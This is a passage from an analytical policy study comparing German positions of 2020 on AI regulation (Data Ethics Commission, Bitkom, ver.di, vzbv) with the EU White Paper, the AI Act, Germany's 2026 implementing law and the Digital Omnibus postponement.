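Berg's sharpest remark was that calls for separate AI regulation went "völlig in die falsche Richtung" (in entirely the wrong direction). He did not say whose calls he meant. The most likely target is the European Commission, which had announced a legislative proposal on AI and published its White Paper in February 2020. Some of the Study Commission's members may also have wanted such a law. The Study Commission's majority is a less likely target, since it had recommended a common European strategy, which need not mean a new law, and Berg had just praised the commission's report. The Data Ethics Commission and the consumer federation vzbv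 had called for a regulation, EUVAS, but it would have covered all algorithmic systems, not only AI.

His main argument was that laws should be neutral between technologies and deal with their effects. This has considerable merit, since a bank that wrongly refuses a loan does the customer the same harm whether it used a neural network or a simple points table. But the Data Ethics Commission had broadened its subject from AI to algorithmic systems for much the same reason, and Bitkom had objected that the category was too broad. A legislator who tried to satisfy both objections would be left with little except the existing law of each sector.

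Berg proposed that rules for companies and authorities using AI in high-risk areas build on each sector's existing regulation and institutions. This works well for medical devices, which already need approval, but it is less useful for a caseworker who follows a program's advice, because the commission had found no specific rule covering that case. eco (2020), which responded on the same day, also warned against setting excessively strict rules in advance. But it was less categorical than Bitkom, and its five guidelines for politicians included examining the legal framework and developing it carefully.

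### The union scorecard

Schröder was satisfied with the same report for other reasons. At the front of the selection for trade-union readers, he compared it with 21 demands that ver.di had made on AI, marking 15 green (met), 4 yellow (partly met) and 2 red (not met). The green ones include a ban on autonomous weapons, early involvement of employees, a rule that anyone who uses a chatbot must disclose it, and a binding check for dangers before anyone uses an AI system.

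The marks record Schröder's own view, and he did not cite a passage for each. Some of the demands he marked green are aims that no report could guarantee, such as that AI must create more jobs than it destroys. Those he marked yellow or red are mostly more specific, and include a statutory right to lifelong training, a separate data protection law for employees, social insurance contributions from platform operators and state support for part-time training. The commission agreed more easily on principles than on new entitlements that would cost money.

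The binding check is harder to explain in this way, because it is quite specific and seems to conflict with limiting requirements to high-risk uses. The two are compatible if every operator makes a brief check, which is needed to tell whether a system is harmless, and only operators of high-risk systems have further duties. But the recommendations on risk do not describe this arrangement. They leave open the choice between approval procedures, which a union could welcome as binding checks, and voluntary commitments, which an industry association would prefer.

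The commission's proposed code of ethics also offers something to both sides. Companies, employees and other interested groups would draft it together, on the model of the German code for good corporate governance, which would give unions a say in the text. But companies and public authorities could only measure their own conduct against it, which is closer to the voluntary code Bitkom wanted than to the binding one the Data Ethics Commission had proposed.

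Dehmel and Schröder's joint project group on work left a similar choice open. According to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the group thought AI was changing too quickly and had too many uses for detailed legislation. It wanted the legislator to set the essential conditions and enable those who set norms to shape the use of AI. A trade unionist could take this to mean agreements between employers and employees' representatives, but Bitkom could just as well take it to mean technical standards and industry codes of conduct.

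Such compromises are normal when six parliamentary groups choose a commission's 38 members, and members who rejected the majority's wording could submit dissenting votes. The recommendations were not binding, so Bitkom and ver.di did not have to settle which reading was right. Legislators drafting a law would have to decide whether the check was compulsory, which systems needed it and who would carry it out.

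## What became of the proposals in German policy and EU law, 2020–2026

The Data Ethics Commission had addressed its largest proposal, the regulation EUVAS, to the EU. In February 2020, four months after the opinion, the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, which set out options for a law for consultation. The White Paper lists the Data Ethics Commission's five-level system, a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme as examples of member states acting separately, which the European Commission feared would fragment the single market. The European Commission used the German opinion as a reason for a European law but did not adopt the opinion's design for one.

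The White Paper had two classes, compared with the pyramid's five. An application would normally be high-risk only if it was used in a listed sector, such as health care, transport or energy, and the particular use made significant risks likely. Software that schedules hospital appointments meets the first condition but not the second. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, would be high-risk in any sector. Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, records, accuracy and human oversight, and their systems would need a conformity assessment, a check before sale that a product meets the law. All other applications would remain under existing law, with a voluntary label available to companies.

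### The replies from Berlin

In its reply that year, Germany's federal government (the Bundesregierung) considered two classes too few. It asked the European Commission to work out a finer scheme with the member states, graded by both the severity and the likelihood of harm. It held that applications without "Schädigungspotenzial" (potential for harm) should face no specific control. The government probably drew on the opinion it had commissioned from the Data Ethics Commission, which contains both the word and the idea, but it left no proof of this. It did not name that commission or call for five levels anywhere in its 28-page reply. The closest it came was a remark near the end that other experts' proposals could enter the discussion on governance.

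The government also doubted the two-part test, because a test that immediately needed exceptions was probably too narrow. It wanted a public-interest check on which further duties were needed, a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report incidents. It supported conformity assessment before sale and wanted existing national authorities to supervise, with new ones only where none existed. For product safety it preferred a horizontal law with room for sectoral exceptions. These positions were fairly close to the Data Ethics Commission's. On liability the government was closer to Bitkom and was reluctant to accept EU-wide strict liability for operators of AI, because the danger of a car comes from the car itself, whether a person or an AI system drives it.

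Bitkom (2020) replied to the White Paper on 12 June. It saw no need in principle for a specific AI law and wrote that the European Commission had not yet proved that one was necessary. It wanted any new rules to be sectoral. If strict duties were introduced, Bitkom wanted them only for high-risk applications, and it thought combining sector and use could be a reasonable way to identify these. However, it worried that a list of sectors would put whole industries under general suspicion, and suggested dropping the list if nobody could find clear criteria for it.

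The reply does not mention the three tiers that Bitkom had outlined ten weeks earlier. The association had less reason to promote them, because the White Paper already left low-risk systems alone. Bitkom also partly accepted checks before use, which its tiers had left out. It recommended considering self-regulation in addition to mandatory conformity assessments for high-risk systems.

Bitkom repeated its best argument, that a risk assessment must also consider what happens without AI. The White Paper already contained a partial answer, that people are biased too but the same bias in an AI system can affect many more people. Bitkom also made the practical objection that a company often needs personal data to test whether a system discriminates, but the GDPR does not let it collect that data. This objection deserved more attention than it got in the German debate. The EU later addressed it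 in Article 10 of the AI Act, which allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

### vzbv's two evaluations

In April and October 2020, the consumer federation vzbv took the recommendations it considered most important and checked how far the government and the European Commission had carried them out. It rated each on a five-point scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented" and noted whether work had begun. In April, it rated the recommendations on risk-based regulation, profiling, anonymisation and data trustees as "hardly" implemented, and those on data portability, the right to take one's data to another provider, as "partly" implemented.

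vzbv's main complaint about the White Paper was that it had only two classes and looked for high risk only in certain sectors. As an example of what this would miss, it described personality analyses based on social media data that help to decide who may use an online marketplace. It also found the White Paper's idea of harm too narrow, because it neglected economic damage and effects on society.

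By October the government had replied to the White Paper. vzbv acknowledged that the government now wanted a somewhat finer scale, but still judged that both it and the European Commission fell well short of the recommendations. vzbv also saw no plans for the national competence centre. It suspected strong pressure from business, but cited only the results as evidence.

These marks are useful as a record of what consumer advocates found lacking, but less useful as a measurement. vzbv had helped write the recommendations it was marking, chose which ones to include, and gave a single mark for the work of two very different institutions. It was also early to judge in April 2020, since the European Commission had so far published only a consultation paper.

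### The pyramid, the three tiers and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That August, Bitkom (2021) welcomed the proposal's risk-based approach and asked for more precision. Ten months earlier, Berg had said that calls for separate AI regulation went in entirely the wrong direction. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table compares it with the two German schemes.

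| | Data Ethics Commission, 2019 | Bitkom, April 2020 | AI Act, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form | One EU regulation for all algorithmic systems, plus sectoral laws | Demanded sectoral assessment, but sketched general tiers with sectoral codes | One EU regulation for AI systems, linked to existing product laws |
| Classes | Five | Three | Usually counted as four: prohibited, high-risk, transparency duties, all others |
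| Bans | Level 5, complete or partial | Generally critical uses, preferably with a review date | Listed practices (Article 5) |
| Lowest class | No special duties | No special duties | No duties based on risk; voluntary codes |
| Likelihood of harm | In the definition of criticality, not in the recommendations | Demanded, but not built into the tiers | In the definition of risk (Article 3) |
| Approval before use | By an authority, possible from level 3 | None | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, mostly by the provider |
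| Supervision | Sectoral authorities with a national competence centre | Sectoral authorities with a competence centre | National authorities, existing or new |

The Data Ethics Commission prevailed on the form of the law. Bitkom had wanted each sector to keep its own rules, but the EU passed a horizontal regulation, the AI Act. The Act is narrower than EUVAS because it covers only AI. Its definition requires a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, so a simple points table that a bank draws up by hand to score customers would probably fall outside it. Berg had objected to drawing this kind of line between technologies.

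Bitkom's side did better on lower-risk systems. The AI Act does not list dynamic pricing, the Data Ethics Commission's example for level 2, as high-risk, so it requires neither a label nor a published risk assessment. vzbv's example of the online marketplace would probably escape the high-risk duties too. The Act's transparency duties apply only in particular situations, such as when people talk to a chatbot or see artificially generated images. This keeps the Data Ethics Commission's demand that nobody should mistake a machine for a human, but drops the general labelling duty that Bitkom had called impractical. As passed in 2024, the Act also included one duty that covered harmless systems. Article 4 required every provider and professional user to make sure their staff understood AI well enough.

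Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Bitkom, the Data Ethics Commission and the federal government had all wanted likelihood to count, but the definition may not have come from them, since product safety experts have long defined risk this way. It matters less in practice than the dispute of 2020 suggests, because companies find their risk class by looking for their use in the Act's lists, not by calculating a probability. Those with a listed use can leave the high-risk class only under narrow conditions, for example if the system performs only a minor preparatory task.

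Both sides had accepted bans. Bitkom had wanted a date for reviewing them. Article 112 comes close to this by requiring the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changes.

The EU's AI Act is a compromise on approval before use. For credit checks by a dominant lender, the Data Ethics Commission had considered approval by an authority, while Bitkom would have relied on safeguards and a sectoral code. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk regardless of the market power of the company doing it. The provider must document and test the system but checks its own compliance. The lender must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and a rejected customer can ask for an explanation.

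### Influence and resemblance

Wendehorst (2021), co-chair of the Data Ethics Commission, compared its opinion with the EU's 2021 proposal in a set of slides, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. She concluded that the proposal had taken many of the German points into account, including the risk-based approach, the broad notion of AI and the role of sectoral authorities. But she warned that the two documents' similar-looking pyramids should not hide important differences: under the proposal, providers would mostly assess themselves, affected people would have no right to an explanation, and consumers received little attention.

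Some of Wendehorst's objections to the proposal no longer apply to the final Act. She had asked why the ban on social scoring bound only public authorities and why emotion recognition was not treated as high-risk. The Act extends the ban to private companies, adds emotion recognition to the high-risk list and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. These changes moved the text closer to the Data Ethics Commission's position between 2021 and 2024. Wendehorst had also questioned self-assessment, but the Act still requires independent bodies to assess high-risk systems only in some biometric cases and where product law already demands it.

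None of this shows that the German opinion caused the changes. Its documented influence is the passage in the White Paper, where it helped to justify EU action. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act traces the preparatory work to the Commission's own High-Level Expert Group, which had 52 members and began work in 2018, the same year as the Data Ethics Commission. Two expert bodies working on the same problem at the same time could easily have arrived at similar ideas. Wendehorst knew the opinion better than almost anyone, which gives her judgement weight but may also have made her more likely to see its influence in later work.

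The evidence for Bitkom's influence is even weaker. The Act resembles Bitkom's position on low-risk cases, self-assessment and the definition of risk. But the White Paper had already limited strict duties to high-risk applications before Bitkom published its detailed statement in April 2020. That statement therefore cannot have been the source of the limit, though Bitkom may have helped to preserve it.

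### Bitkom and the German implementing law

The AI Act applies directly, but each member state has to name the authorities that enforce it. Germany's bill gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, among other things. Other authorities, such as the financial supervisor BaFin, remain responsible for their own fields. The agency would also house a coordination and competence centre, similar to the national competence centre that the Data Ethics Commission had proposed and Bitkom had supported. Six years earlier, vzbv had looked for that shared proposal in vain.

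In *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, Bitkom's written evidence for a Bundestag hearing on 23 March 2026, Pawelczyk (2026) called the division of work complex but pragmatic and welcome. His main complaint was that each of the 16 states would choose its own authority to supervise AI in its public bodies. A company selling the same software to several states could then face different interpretations of the same EU law. He wanted a uniform national solution that respected the constitution, but did not describe one. He also wanted a binding rule on which authority leads when several are responsible for the same company.

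Bitkom's emphasis changed between 2020, when it relied on the sectors' own institutions to keep general AI rules away, and 2026, when it wanted more central control than the bill offered. It still worried that several authorities might judge the same tool differently, a concern it had already raised in its answer to the Data Ethics Commission. Now that common rules exist, that concern is an argument for applying them consistently.

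Other arguments have hardly changed. Pawelczyk asked the legislator to rule out "gold-plating", national requirements that go beyond EU law. In 2020, Bitkom had similarly feared that Germany might shut itself off from algorithms that were legal elsewhere. The bill lets authorities exercise some of their powers through programming interfaces, with remote access to running systems. Bitkom wanted them to consult the operator first and to limit the scope of this access. The Data Ethics Commission's live interface would have gone further by allowing continuous monitoring, but Bitkom's concern for trade secrets is the same. Bitkom also cited a company survey again, in which 93 percent rated the effort of implementing the AI Act as rather or very high. Like its GDPR survey of 2020, this measures only the burden on companies.

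The committee responsible for digital affairs recommended the bill on 10 June with the votes of the CDU/CSU and SPD. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) lists the committee's amendments. They partly met Bitkom's requests by adding a joint federal and state committee on AI and giving the competence centre the new task of promoting uniform application, but they did not include a binding rule on the leading authority. They also gave the competence centre a role in complex cases under the EU's Machinery Regulation, so the central body will sometimes be involved in applying a sectoral law.

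The next day, hours before the planned vote in the full Bundestag, Bitkom (2026) published a statement by Susanne Dehmel, who had sat on the Study Commission on AI. She called the law good news for companies because it gave them more legal certainty, and again described the Federal Network Agency's central role as pragmatic. But she repeated the demand for binding coordination and warned that 16 interpretations would be the opposite of the harmonisation the AI Act was meant to achieve. The European Commission had made much the same case against fragmentation in 2020, when Bitkom still saw no need for an AI law. Dehmel's statement does not prove that Bitkom has changed its mind about that need, because an association commenting on how to enforce a law has little to gain from disputing whether the law should exist.

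### The postponement

Most of the duties that the two sides had argued about do not yet apply. The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

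The delay gives companies the time Bitkom requested in 2020 to adapt applications already in use, but it keeps the risk classes and the principle of a horizontal law. The same amendments also banned apps that generate fake nude images of real people.

The delay also affects how much Germany can learn from its new arrangement. Under the amendments the Bundestag's committee recommended, the government must evaluate the authorities within 18 months of the law taking effect, and again within three years. If the law took effect in the summer of 2026, the first evaluation would be due around the start of 2028, when providers of credit-scoring software will only just have become subject to the high-risk duties.
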